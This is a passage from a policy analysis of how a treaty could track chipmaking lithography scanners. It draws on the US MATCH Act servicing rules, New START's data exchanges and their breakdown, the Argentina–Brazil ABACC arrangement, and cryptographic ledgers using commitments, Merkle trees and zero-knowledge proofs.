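| House bill, 2 April 2026 | Equipment in advanced Chinese fabs and those of named companies, and immersion scanners almost anywhere in China | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| House substitute, late April 2026 | Equipment in key Chinese fabs | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
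| American Enterprise Institute report | Immersion scanners above a technical threshold, whoever owns them | Allies end servicing | No deadline |

Under a policy of denial, officials refuse applications as a rule. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant persuades them to approve. The House bill of 2 April exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

The definition of servicing matters most for the records. The text of 2 April defines it to cover work on equipment "whether in-person or remote", including testing, diagnosing, troubleshooting and software updates. It is unclear whether merely receiving an automatic signal from a scanner would count as servicing by ASML, but an engineer who used the signal to find a fault would certainly be diagnosing. A careful company might switch off the connection to avoid the risk.

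The ban would therefore stop three of the four kinds of record in the earlier table. There would be no visits, no remote diagnosis and, under the bill's separate limits on exports, no legal orders for spare parts. ASML would still have its sales file and a last service date for each machine. Suppose that owners move or scrap 3% of their scanners each year. The share of ASML's entries that were still right after t years would be

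$$A_t = 0.97^t$$

or 97% after one year and 86% after five. In a fleet of 340 machines, about 48 entries would be wrong by then, and ASML would not know which. Five years is a relevant period because the House bill would expire five years after it became law. If states agreed on a registry around that time, its early history of Chinese scanners would have a gap exactly where the advanced fabs are.

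Supporters of the ban can reasonably answer that they want the machines to stop working, and that a scanner that cannot print needs less watching. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that with continued servicing, China's immersion fleet could run indefinitely and undermine every limit on new sales. A treaty to restrict chipmaking would have a similar aim.

The answer depends on whether the machines would stop. The December article in the Hindustan Times cites a lithography specialist, under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein, who expects the machines to pass to Aishengna. That company could hire ASML's local staff, take the scanners apart and extract their data. IO+ reports that critics similarly warn that Chinese chipmakers could modify and copy the machines they already have. In that case the service records would continue, but a Chinese state-owned company would write them.

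This prediction comes partly from people with an interest in the outcome. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up Chinese development, but his company has up to $9 billion of sales at risk. Others agree with him. In a report carried by Euronext, Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, said that American controls had already created a business case for Chinese lithography. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry in any case. If he is right, the loss of information would happen even without a ban, though a ban would make it happen sooner.

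Fabs that lost ASML's support would probably manage for a while with stored parts and third-party engineers. Output would fall as the parts ran out, and owners might strip some machines to keep others running. That would be a bad time to lose the service records, because a lens might be moved from one scanner to another and a sales file would not show the change.

### The bill in December 2026

The Dutch government opposed the MATCH Act through the end of the year. Zhang reports that on a visit to Beijing on 25 November, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said he was focused on making sure it would not pass. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last of the lawmakers whose approval the Act needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Act had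 not yet become law.

Negotiators had also softened the rule on servicing. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. The effect of this change depends on how often Washington gives permission. If it nearly always refuses, ASML will lose track of the machines much as it would have under the April text.

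If Washington often approves applications, it will learn a good deal, because each one would presumably have to name the customer, the site, the machine and the work, four of the fields that a registry would contain. American officials would then build up their own partial list of Chinese scanners without a treaty or giving China anything similar in return. The House substitute already requires part of such a list, in an annual report to Congress that names the key Chinese fabs and their owners.

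Chinese fab owners would know this each time they called ASML. Some would accept it to keep a production line running. Others would turn to an engineer who reports to no one, and ASML's record of the machine would end with the company's last visit.

A treaty could try to preserve ASML's view of the machines without allowing repairs, by letting its engineers visit a scanner only to read its serial numbers. But owners admit engineers to fix their machines, and would have no reason to admit one who could only inspect them unless the treaty required it.

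## Rivals that hold each other's records: New START and Argentina–Brazil

Two rivals could also send their records straight to each other, without going through the manufacturer or an international secretariat. The United States and Russia did this for their long-range nuclear weapons under New START, a treaty in force from February 2011 to February 2026. Argentina and Brazil have checked each other's nuclear material since the early 1990s through a small agency they own together. The Russian–American exchange was far more detailed, but it broke down. The South American arrangement still works, partly because the two countries stopped being serious rivals.

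### The list that each side gave the other

New START allowed each country 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each government kept a list of its own weapons and sent a full copy to the other. No third party held the records or ruled on them.

The US government explained the rules to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, each side had to give the other its first list of the number and type of weapons at each base, their technical data and the coordinates of missile silos. A side that received the list did not thereby accept it as correct. Each side also gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, a number that it applied once and never reused, and that the other side's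 inspectors could read.

The two countries kept the lists current by sending each other notices:

| Event | When the other side had to hear of it |
|---|---|
| A solid-fuel missile leaves the factory | At least 48 hours before |
| A missile changes place or status | Within five days |
| A country destroys or converts a weapon | 30 days before the work starts, then within five days of its start and of its end |
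| A six-month period ends | The whole list again, within 30 days |

Under New START, when a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for repairs, both the missile and the silo became "non-deployed", and the other side had to be told within five days. If the missile then went to a depot, the journey could last no more than 30 days. Only warhead numbers were reported more slowly, since the two sides updated them every six months. Under IAEA safeguards, by comparison, a transfer can go unreported for two months.

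The U.S. Department of Defense has published a message template for prototype missiles, with lines for the type, technical data, unique identifier, location and date of change. The same template would work for a scanner if "type" were changed to "model".

The messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that the two governments set up in the late 1980s to exchange urgent notices at any hour. The centres pass messages on without judging whether they are true. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports that the two sides had exchanged 19,852 notifications and carried out 328 inspections by about 2020. The notifications averaged about six a day. A scanner exchange would carry far fewer messages. Two notices for each of the 327 systems that ASML sold in 2025 would have come to fewer than two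 a day.

Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, and the two used nearly all of them until the pandemic. On ten of these, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. The other eight were at sites with only non-deployed weapons.

### Factory gates and shipyards

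The 48-hour notice gave the other side time to point a satellite at the factory. Earlier treaties had gone further. From 1988 to 2009, American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile plant at Votkinsk to check what came out.

A scanner treaty could use the older method to count the machines that Aishengna builds and delivers within China. Inspectors at the factory gate could recognise a scanner in a crate, which a satellite could not. If the company reaches its reported goal of 20 machines in 2027, they would check one about every 18 days. They would need to look inside every crate big enough to hold a scanner's main parts, but would not need to see the production line. They would not detect a secret second factory.

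New START's treatment of shipyards would be more dangerous to copy. The two countries kept a submarine listed at its home base while it was in a shipyard for repair, so that inspectors would not have to enter a yard full of sensitive technology. They accepted this because satellites can generally follow submarines. If a scanner in a refurbishment workshop stayed listed at its home fab, nobody could confirm from outside that it was in the workshop.

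The rule for bombers is more useful. The list recorded both a bomber's home base and its current location, so a plane could appear twice without being counted twice. A scanner registry could do the same for machines on loan or away for an upgrade.

### What the public could see

Article VII of New START let each country publish data about its own weapons. Each needed the other's agreement to publish the other's data, except for three totals: deployed missiles and bombers, their warheads, and all launchers and bombers together. Both countries had to keep coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams secret unless they agreed otherwise. The 1991 START treaty had been more open. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol START Treaty* lists the six-monthly data among the information that could become public after three months.

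Outsiders could follow the main result from the totals alone. In March 2012, U.S. State Department figures showed 1,737 American and 1,492 Russian warheads. Ten years later the numbers were 1,515 and 1,474, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*.

National totals would be worth publishing for scanners too, since outsiders can already estimate them roughly. Publishing them would also let countries outside the exchange check them. If China declared 330 foreign-made immersion scanners and the makers' sales files showed 345 deliveries, the Dutch and Japanese governments could ask about the other 15 without seeing a list of fabs.

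The secrecy rules protected each country's details from journalists, companies and other governments. They gave no protection from the rival, who received everything.

### How the exchange stopped

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the two sides never resumed them. The notices continued, even during the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In August 2022, Russia formally closed its bases to inspectors. *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, gives Moscow's reasons: Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian planes, and inspectors had trouble with transit visas and payments. Russia said the United States could therefore inspect while Russia could not.

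Whether or not these obstacles were the real reason, they are easy to foresee. American sanctions already cover a good part of China's chip industry. A scanner treaty should guarantee inspectors' visas, flights and bank payments in advance, so that neither side can blame sanctions for refusing an inspection.

In January 2023, the United States found Russia in breach of New START for refusing inspections. President Putin announced in February that Russia was suspending its participation. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* lists his conditions for a return: the United States had to end its support for Ukraine, and Britain and France had to join arms control talks. Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits, but it stopped sending data and, by March, notifications.

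The United States first responded in March by withholding its six-monthly data, though it kept sending notices, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Sputnik's *US Continues to Provide All Notifications, But Biannual Data on New START* (2023). On 1 June it announced further measures and stopped reporting changes in the status and location of its missiles. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called Russia's suspension "legally invalid", but the data exchange did not resume.

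The American response was reasonable, but it shows a weakness of direct exchange. When one side withholds its records, the other's only obvious penalty is to withhold its own, which leaves both with less information. If both countries had reported to a secretariat, the United States could have kept filing its data there without giving Russia data and getting none in return.

Russia offered in September 2025 to respect the limits for another year. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to discuss how to reduce nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no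 steps towards limits.

### What each side could still know

Neither country could take back the lists it had already sent. The last full Russian list in American hands dated from September 2022, which made it almost three and a half years old when the treaty ended. How much such a list was still worth depended on what satellites could add:

| | While the exchange worked | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
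| Silos, submarines and bombers | Listed with their bases | Mostly visible to satellites |
| Missiles in storage | Listed by number and place | Last known place |
| Warheads on each missile | Declared, with spot checks | Estimates |
| Test launches | Advance notice, with recordings of up to five flights a year | Advance notice under a separate agreement from 1988 |

Warheads were the hardest to verify. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia declared 1,549 in September 2022, one below the limit. Two more warheads on a single missile would have broken the treaty, and no satellite could have detected them.

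The U.S. State Department (2025) told Congress that without Russian data it could not give Russia's totals or certify that Russia was complying. Some officials nevertheless said they saw no evidence of a breach. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, calls such claims misleading if the United States cannot monitor compliance. She is right about warheads, but a large build-up of silos or submarines would be hard to hide, so the lack of evidence for one is some evidence that it has not happened.

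The treaty's end also removed some of the support for satellite monitoring. New START had forbidden each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide weapons from them in ways that impeded verification. NTI, an American non-profit, points out that the US executive branch no longer has to certify to the Senate each year that its satellites are good enough for this monitoring.

When the New START data exchanges stopped, the United States lost its view of Russia's warheads but kept a fair view of its launchers. If a scanner exchange stopped, each side would lose sight of nearly all the other's new machines. The last list exchanged would go out of date slowly, but it would include none of the machines built since, and satellites could not fill the gap.

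### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil both had secret programmes to enrich uranium, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each had reason to fear that the other wanted a bomb. Relations improved as elected governments replaced military ones. Each country told the other about its enrichment work shortly before announcing it to the world, Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1987, and their presidents then visited each other's plants.

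In July 1991, Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. They created a common system of accounting and an office to run it, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in Rio de Janeiro. A plant operator reports to its own national authority, which reports to ABACC. Inspectors from each country then check the other's plants. Most of them work for their own country's nuclear bodies and serve ABACC only during a mission. The agency's two top officials, one from each country, take turns as its head.

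Argentina and Brazil therefore share records less directly through ABACC than the parties to New START do. The joint office holds the records, rather than each government simply receiving the other's, and it must report any discrepancy it finds to a commission with two members from each country. Argentine inspectors still learn a good deal about the Brazilian plants they visit. But they work under ABACC's secrecy rules, and Brazilian colleagues in the same office can read their reports.

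The weakness of this arrangement is that two friendly governments might overlook each other's violations, either as a favour or because both wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. Other countries had no reason to trust ABACC's findings. In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which took effect in 1994. ABACC passes the accounts to the IAEA, and the two agencies coordinate their inspections but reach their own conclusions. Both countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they would have to accept IAEA safeguards even if ABACC closed. If the friendship ended, the IAEA would still have the records, whereas no outside body held the records for New START.

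ABACC has lasted for more than 30 years, but it has never faced a test like the war in Ukraine. The presidents of Argentina and Brazil had begun to settle their countries' rivalry before they built the agency. ABACC is therefore good evidence that former rivals can inspect each other cheaply and with little friction, but weak evidence that the United States and China could start with mutual inspections.

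### Brazil's covered centrifuges

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which separates the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. At a new plant in Resende, Brazil put panels around its centrifuges to hide them from inspectors, saying it had to protect its own technology. The IAEA wanted to see more, and the dispute became public in 2004. Brazil and the IAEA settled it around the end of that year. The centrifuges stayed covered, but inspectors could see the pipes and valves leading to and from them.

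The compromise was possible because the IAEA's main concern is the uranium, not the machine. Whatever happens behind the panels, the uranium that goes in has to come out. If F kilograms of feed contain a share x_F of uranium-235, P is the product, W the waste, and x_P and x_W their shares, then

$$F = P + W$$

$$F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

Suppose the plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and makes product at 4% and waste at 0.3%. The equations give 111 kg of product and 889 kg of waste. If the inspectors measured only 100 kg of product at 4%, they would ask why. They could not use the equations to detect extra uranium that entered and left through a hidden pipe, which is why the pipes and valves were so important.

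Fab owners could also cover the masks, the control panel and nearby equipment, as long as an inspector could still read the serial numbers on the scanner and its main parts. New START's covered warheads are the better precedent, because its inspectors were also counting objects.

The Brazilian method would not work as well for a scanner's output. Inspectors could count the wafers entering and leaving a covered room, but that count is one of the things the owner most wants to hide. The panels at Resende also made it harder to judge how much the plant could produce. The IAEA could accept that because it was tracking the uranium. A treaty that limits chipmaking is about capacity itself, so it could not allow an owner to conceal the number of machines or their models.

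### A direct exchange between Washington and Beijing

If the two powers exchange records directly, they do not need to find a custodian they both trust. Neither would have to rely on ASML or worry about who had hired the secretariat's staff, and each could check the entries with its own analysts. Under the MIRI draft, both powers would receive the chip registers, partly for this reason.

Countries have more to lose from sharing scanner records with a rival than from sharing missile records. Nuclear powers gain something when a rival knows roughly what they have, because a deterrent works only if the other side believes in it. A country doesn't benefit in this way when a rival learns that one of its fabs has 40 scanners and another has been half idle. The American and Russian arsenals were also similar in size, so each side gave away about as much information as it received.

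The exchange would last only as long as both governments wanted to talk. The United States and China met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association. A registry that depended on the same relationship could stop for reasons unrelated to chips. New START suggests that it need not stop at the first crisis, since the United States and Russia kept exchanging notices through almost a year of war in Ukraine.

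A list kept by two countries would also leave out most of the industry: the leading scanner makers, in the Netherlands and Japan, and the fabs of Taiwan and South Korea, which probably have most of the world's EUV machines between them. If those four governments joined the United States and China, and every pair exchanged records directly, n parties would need

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

separate channels. For six parties that is 15, compared with six if each reported to one office. Fifteen would be manageable, but every sale from the Netherlands to South Korea would have to appear in the same form in all the copies, and somebody would have to decide which copy was right when they differed.

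Taiwan would be the hardest member to add. China claims the island and would be unlikely to exchange official records with its government as an equal. The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem for decades by inspecting nuclear material in Taiwan under an arrangement that includes the United States, without treating Taiwan as a state. That solution requires an international agency willing to receive the data, and a purely bilateral exchange would not have one.

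## Proving compliance without showing the records

Whether a rival or a secretariat holds the list, somebody outside the country can read it. Cryptography might remove much of this risk. A government would hand over cryptographically sealed records, prove mathematically that their contents follow the treaty's rules, and reveal small parts when another state asks. No arms control treaty appears to work this way yet, but researchers have built a prototype of such a system for nuclear warheads, and much of it would also work for lithography machines.

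### Sealing a record

The basic tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any computer file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, an American standard, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a whole library. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from its hash, or to find two inputs with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

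A country could hash the record "4417, fab A, running" and give its rival the hash. If the country later changed the record, the hash would no longer match. But the rival could guess the record. With 5,000 serial numbers, 150 fabs and four kinds of status, there are only 3 million possibilities, and a laptop could hash them all within seconds to see which one matched. The country therefore adds a long random number r to the record m before hashing:

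$$C = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

The symbol ‖ means that one string follows the other. The result, C, is a commitment, a short value that fixes a record without revealing it. To open the commitment, the country reveals r and m, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check C. A commitment should be hiding, so that C gives no clue to m, and binding, so that the country cannot later open C as a different record.

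### Opening one field at a time

A country has to open a simple commitment all at once, but it can open a record field by field if it uses a Merkle tree. For a record with eight fields, the country makes a commitment to each field. It hashes the eight commitments in pairs to get four values, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the two together to get a single value called the root, which is all the rival receives.

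To show that the site field contains "fab A", the country reveals that field, its random number and three hashes, one from each level of the tree. The rival combines them step by step and checks that the result matches the root it already holds. The other seven fields stay hidden. A proof for a tree with n entries needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so a tree with one entry for each of 5,000 scanners would need only 13.

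### Proving a rule without opening anything

Sometimes the rival needs to know only that a hidden field follows a rule. A zero-knowledge proof shows this without revealing anything else about the field. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

A common example uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind checker. The prover wants to convince the checker that the balls differ in colour, without revealing which is red. The checker hides both balls, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. The prover then says whether the checker swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the checker can be confident that the balls differ. The checker still doesn't know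 which is red.

Two governments cannot play 20 rounds every time a machine moves. They could use a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge proof that fits in a single short message. The prover first writes the rule as a list of simple equations, called constraints. For example, if s is 1 for a running machine and 0 for an idle one, the constraint

$$s(s-1) = 0$$

holds only when s has one of the two permitted values. Software then makes one short proof that the prover has hidden values that satisfy every equation on the list.

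### The warhead ledger

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines these tools in a system for tracking nuclear warheads. New START did not cover shorter-range weapons. The US government estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 of them. They are small and mobile, and both countries keep their locations secret. The design came from a project at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, which demonstrated a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

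Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of entries that grows whenever somebody moves, repairs or dismantles the weapon. An entry records the time, place, status and operation, the people responsible, and the numbers of three important parts. The owner commits to each field separately, builds a Merkle tree from these commitments and sends the root to the other country.

Every entry also contains the root of the previous entry. If a country rewrote an old entry, that entry's root would change and no longer match the copy in the next entry. The other country would also still hold the original root.

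With each root, the owner sends a zkSNARK proving that the step from the previous entry to the new one followed the treaty's rules. Perry and Zhukov based their sample rules partly on interviews with retired American officials who had worked with both countries' warhead databases. Each entry must have a later time than the last and a location from an agreed list, and journeys must take a plausible number of hours. A handover between American crews must name two different people. The other country checks the proof as soon as it arrives.

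Honest countries will sometimes break such rules. In one of the paper's examples, a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours on a journey that should take 72 to 80 hours. Russia cannot prove it followed the rule, so it marks the entry as an exception and reveals the field that explains why. The United States can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission. A scanner treaty would need a similar option for machines stuck in customs or damaged on the way.

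At agreed intervals, each country can challenge the other to open chosen fields. In another example, Russia asks for the operation and location in one American entry and learns that the entry records maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. Russia also sees the link to the previous entry. Since maintenance does not move a warhead, Russia can work out that the location in the previous entry was Pantex too. An opened field can therefore reveal more than its own contents, and negotiators should allow for this when they decide how many challenges each side gets.

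Until a challenge opens the links, the rival cannot tell which entries belong to the same warhead. Perry and Zhukov say that this hides even the number of warheads, but the rival could count the commitments, since each country hands over one for every warhead's first record at the start. To keep the number secret, a country would have to pad the list of commitments with blanks.

The design may also have a gap. The proof, as the paper describes it, compares a new entry only with the one before, so it would not stop a country from attaching two new entries to the same old one and using one registered warhead to cover for two real ones. A challenge would expose the fraud only if it opened both links. To stop people from spending a coin twice, Zcash, a digital currency that hides its users' payments, uses a code that becomes public when someone spends the coin and can appear only once. A scanner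 ledger could use the same method.

### Why the ledger uses two hash functions

Each government might suspect that the other had hidden a weakness in its national hash standard. Perry and Zhukov therefore apply an American function, SHA-256, and a Russian one, GOST R 34.11-94, and put the results side by side:

$$H(x) = H_{US}(x) \,\|\, H_{RU}(x)$$

To pass off a different record as the original, a country would need one that gave the same result as the original under each of the two functions. The commitment therefore stays binding even if one function fails. In a treaty with China, the Chinese standard SM3 could replace the Russian function.

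Perry and Zhukov write that a weakness in one function does not affect the overall security, which is right for binding but too strong for secrecy. The rival sees the output of both functions, so if either one leaked its input, the record would be exposed even if the other were secure. An American official worried about a flaw in SM3 would therefore have reason to object. More elaborate ways to combine two functions can preserve both binding and secrecy when one function is weak.

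### What the prototype costs to run

Perry and Zhukov tested their software on a rented Amazon computer with 64 GB of memory, using 92 Russian cases and 59 American ones. The rules came to about 23 million constraints for each country.

| Task | Average result |
|---|---|
| Prepare the hidden values | 4 minutes 25 seconds |
| Make the proof | 32 minutes 50 seconds |
| Check the proof | Under 25 milliseconds |
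| Size of the proof | 384 bytes |

Much of the computation goes into hashing, because hash functions such as SHA-256 were not designed for zero-knowledge proofs. Proving that one field belongs to a Merkle tree takes about 826,000 constraints with SHA-256, but only 4,050 with Poseidon, which was designed for such proofs. Poseidon would make the system much faster, but both governments would have to rely on a newer function that neither has adopted as a national standard.

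Even the slow version would be fast enough for scanners, which take far longer than half an hour to move. Take an assumed registry of 5,000 scanners with 12 events each a year, such as service visits, upgrades and changes of status. That makes 60,000 entries. At 37.25 minutes each, including the preparation, the proofs would take

$$60{,}000 \times 37.25 \text{ minutes} = 37{,}250 \text{ hours} \approx 4.3 \text{ machine-years}$$

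of computing every year. Five computers like the one in the test could just keep up. Checking all 60,000 proofs would take about 25 minutes.

Storage would be no problem either. The receiving country can discard each proof after checking it, keeping 79 bytes for the commitment and up to 140 for the answer to a challenge. Over 30 years, 1.8 million entries would take up about 0.4 GB, which fits on a memory stick. The software would be the expensive part, because each government's experts would want to examine it line by line. The computers that make the proofs would also need good protection, because they have to read the secret records.

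### An illustration: scanner 4417 moves to another fab

Nobody has built such a ledger for scanners. The example below is invented, and reuses the machine that moved from fab A to fab B in the discussion of nuclear accounting. This time the national authority keeps the entries hidden:

| Field | Last entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 4417 | 4417 |
| Model | NXT:1980Di | NXT:1980Di |
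| Lens number | L-208 | L-208 |
| Site | Fab A | Fab B |
| Status | Running | In transit |
| Event | Service visit | Relocation |
| Date | 3 April | 12 May |
| Previous entry | Root of the February entry | Root of the April entry |

The owner reports the move to the national authority, which fills in the eight fields, builds the Merkle tree and makes a proof. The proof shows that the new entry follows rules the parties agreed in advance. These rules require that the serial number, model and lens have not changed, that the date is later than the last one, and that both fabs are on the list of declared sites. The other side must also already hold the April entry, and no other entry can have replaced it.

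The authority sends the root and the proof to the secretariat or directly to the rival. The recipient checks the proof and learns that some scanner in the country has had a lawful event, but not which machine or fab was involved or whether anything moved.

In June, engineers finish installing the scanner at fab B, and the authority adds an entry with the status "running". A few weeks later, that entry is selected for a challenge. Entries should be chosen using a public source of random numbers, so that neither side can steer the choice. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests this method for choosing which missile silos a country should show to satellites.

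The country reveals the recorded site, serial number and lens number. Inspectors go to fab B and look for scanner 4417 with lens L-208. If it is missing, the country cannot claim to have recorded a different location. Without the visit, the revealed fields would prove only that the country had not changed its record, so the ledger still depends on inspectors. If the inspectors worked for a secretariat, the secretariat could keep the revealed fields from the rival.

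The timing of a commitment could reveal which event it records. If a satellite photographed trucks leaving fab A on 12 May and a commitment arrived that afternoon, the rival could guess that it recorded that shipment. Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that satellite observations could help link warhead entries. The authority could avoid this by sending the same number of commitments every Friday, adding dummy commitments in quiet weeks. The rival would then learn of each event up to a week late, which seems a minor drawback for machines that take so long to move.

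### Proving a national total

A treaty that limited chipmaking might cap the number of scanners in each country. To check the cap, the other side needs to know something about all the entries together, and the proofs for single entries do not provide that. Adding hashes doesn't help, because the sum of two hashes is meaningless. A different kind of commitment, which the cryptographer Torben Pedersen described in 1991, does allow addition:

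$$C = g^m h^r \bmod p$$

Here m is the number of scanners at a fab and r is a secret random number. The numbers g, h and p are public, p is prime, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents:

$$C_1 C_2 = g^{m_1+m_2}\, h^{r_1+r_2} \bmod p$$

The product is therefore a commitment to the total. The following example uses p = 47, g = 2 and h = 3, which are small enough to check by hand:

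| Fab | Scanners | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 37 |

The country publishes the three commitments, 14, 2 and 3. The checker multiplies them to get 84, which leaves a remainder of 37. The country then announces that it has 20 scanners and that its random numbers add up to 14. The checker calculates the remainder of 2²⁰ × 3¹⁴, also gets 37, and accepts the total without having seen the number of scanners at any fab. Inspectors who visited fab A could ask the country to open only that fab's commitment, then check that there are ten machines.

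Real systems use much larger numbers, because anyone could break this example. Dividing 2¹⁹ by 47 leaves 3, so h is a power of g. A country that knew this could claim to have 16 scanners and random numbers adding up to 13, and the check would still give 37. With large numbers, nobody knows a practical way to find such a relationship, but whoever chooses g and h could pick a pair whose relationship they already know. The governments should therefore derive both from a public text by a method agreed in advance.

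A country could also cheat with a negative entry. If it had 25 scanners, it could invent a fourth fab with minus five scanners and announce a total of 20. To rule this out, the country would have to attach a zero-knowledge proof that each entry lies between zero and some maximum. The same technique would let a country keep even the total secret, by proving only that the cap minus the total is not negative.

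The totals would also have to agree with the ledger. Otherwise, a country could commit to a total of 10 scanners at fab A but list 12 there in the ledger. A zkSNARK could prove that the two match, but it would have to cover thousands of entries at once. Perry and Zhukov's prototype doesn't include such a proof, so nobody knows how long it would take to generate.

A published total would still let a rival estimate national chip capacity more closely than sales figures would, though not the capacity of each fab. If a country had only two chipmakers, each could subtract its own machines from the total to find how many the other had. A total that rose by one in the week after a delivery would also confirm where the machine had gone. Publishing twice a year would make single deliveries harder to trace.

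### An escrow for a country that fears a full declaration

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018; journal publication 2019) had earlier proposed a simpler system, using North Korea as its example. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites early in any agreement, but North Korea could fear that the list would be used to target them if talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would write the full list at the start but hand over only the root of a Merkle tree built from it. It would then reveal the sites one by one as the talks progressed.

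Philippe and colleagues use the tree as a map. They lay a grid over North Korea with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, which gives 420 × 360 = 151,200 points. Each point has its own place in the tree, and that place holds a commitment either to the details of a site or to nothing. They expected North Korea to have only 100 to 200 sites to declare, but an outsider could not tell which points contained them. The details of each site are sealed in layers, so North Korea could reveal the type of facility first and the number of warheads only shortly before an inspection.

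The map also helps to test whether the list is complete. If the United States suspected a site somewhere, it would send the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether the map marked a site there. If it did, inspectors would visit at some later stage. If it did not, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection. North Korea would have good reason to declare every site at the start, because it could not add one after somebody had found it. Each answer would reveal a little of the map, so a treaty would have to limit how many questions the other side could ask.

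For scanners, arranging the tree by serial number would be better than arranging it by coordinates. The Netherlands could go through ASML's sales file and ask China to prove that every machine ASML had delivered was in the registry. China could do this without showing where any of them was, and a machine it had left out would appear as an empty place in the tree. This may be the most useful thing cryptography could add to a registry, because it checks two independent sets of records against each other and reveals very little else. It would not help with Aishengna's scanners, since outsiders have no list of their serial numbers.

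The escrow suits a freeze better than a working industry. Philippe and colleagues assume that North Korea would agree not to move its weapons between sites, and suggest that satellites could watch for movements. Fabs buy, move and upgrade scanners all the time. A registry could make a new tree every six months, but it would need linked entries like those in the warhead ledger to show how each machine moved between sites.

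### Ledgers that officials can read

Other trials have aimed only to stop people from quietly changing records that officials can still read. In March 2020 the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, launched a prototype called SLAFKA with Finland's nuclear regulator and the University of New South Wales. It is a shared ledger modelled on Finland's nuclear accounts. Each block of entries contains the hash of the previous block, and several participants hold copies, so anyone who altered an old entry would leave a mismatch that the others could find.

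SLAFKA has three fictional operators and three fictional regulators. Each operator can see only its own material. The national and regional regulators see everything, and the international one sees everything except the exact position of material within a site. A scanner secretariat could have access similar to the international regulator's, so its staff would know which fab holds a machine but not which production line it is on.

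According to the Stimson Center, inspectors could follow changes as operators entered them, instead of waiting 30 to 60 days for a report. The software would also prevent most mismatches between domestic shipments and receipts, because a receiver can only accept the sender's data and must enter any difference separately. This makes a match weaker evidence, as with batch names copied from shipping papers. A scanner ledger should therefore require the receiver to type in the serial number from the machine before seeing the sender's entry.

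SLAFKA was a demonstration with invented data, and its designers had no security requirements to meet. Each participant approves its own transactions, so a participant could in theory enter one that breaks the rules. The Stimson Center proposes more work on this and accepts that no ledger can make a wrong entry accurate.

The system protects a company's records from its competitors but not from the regulators. That would work well inside a country, where fabs have to report to their national authority anyway. Between the United States and China, it would not settle the argument over who may read the entries.

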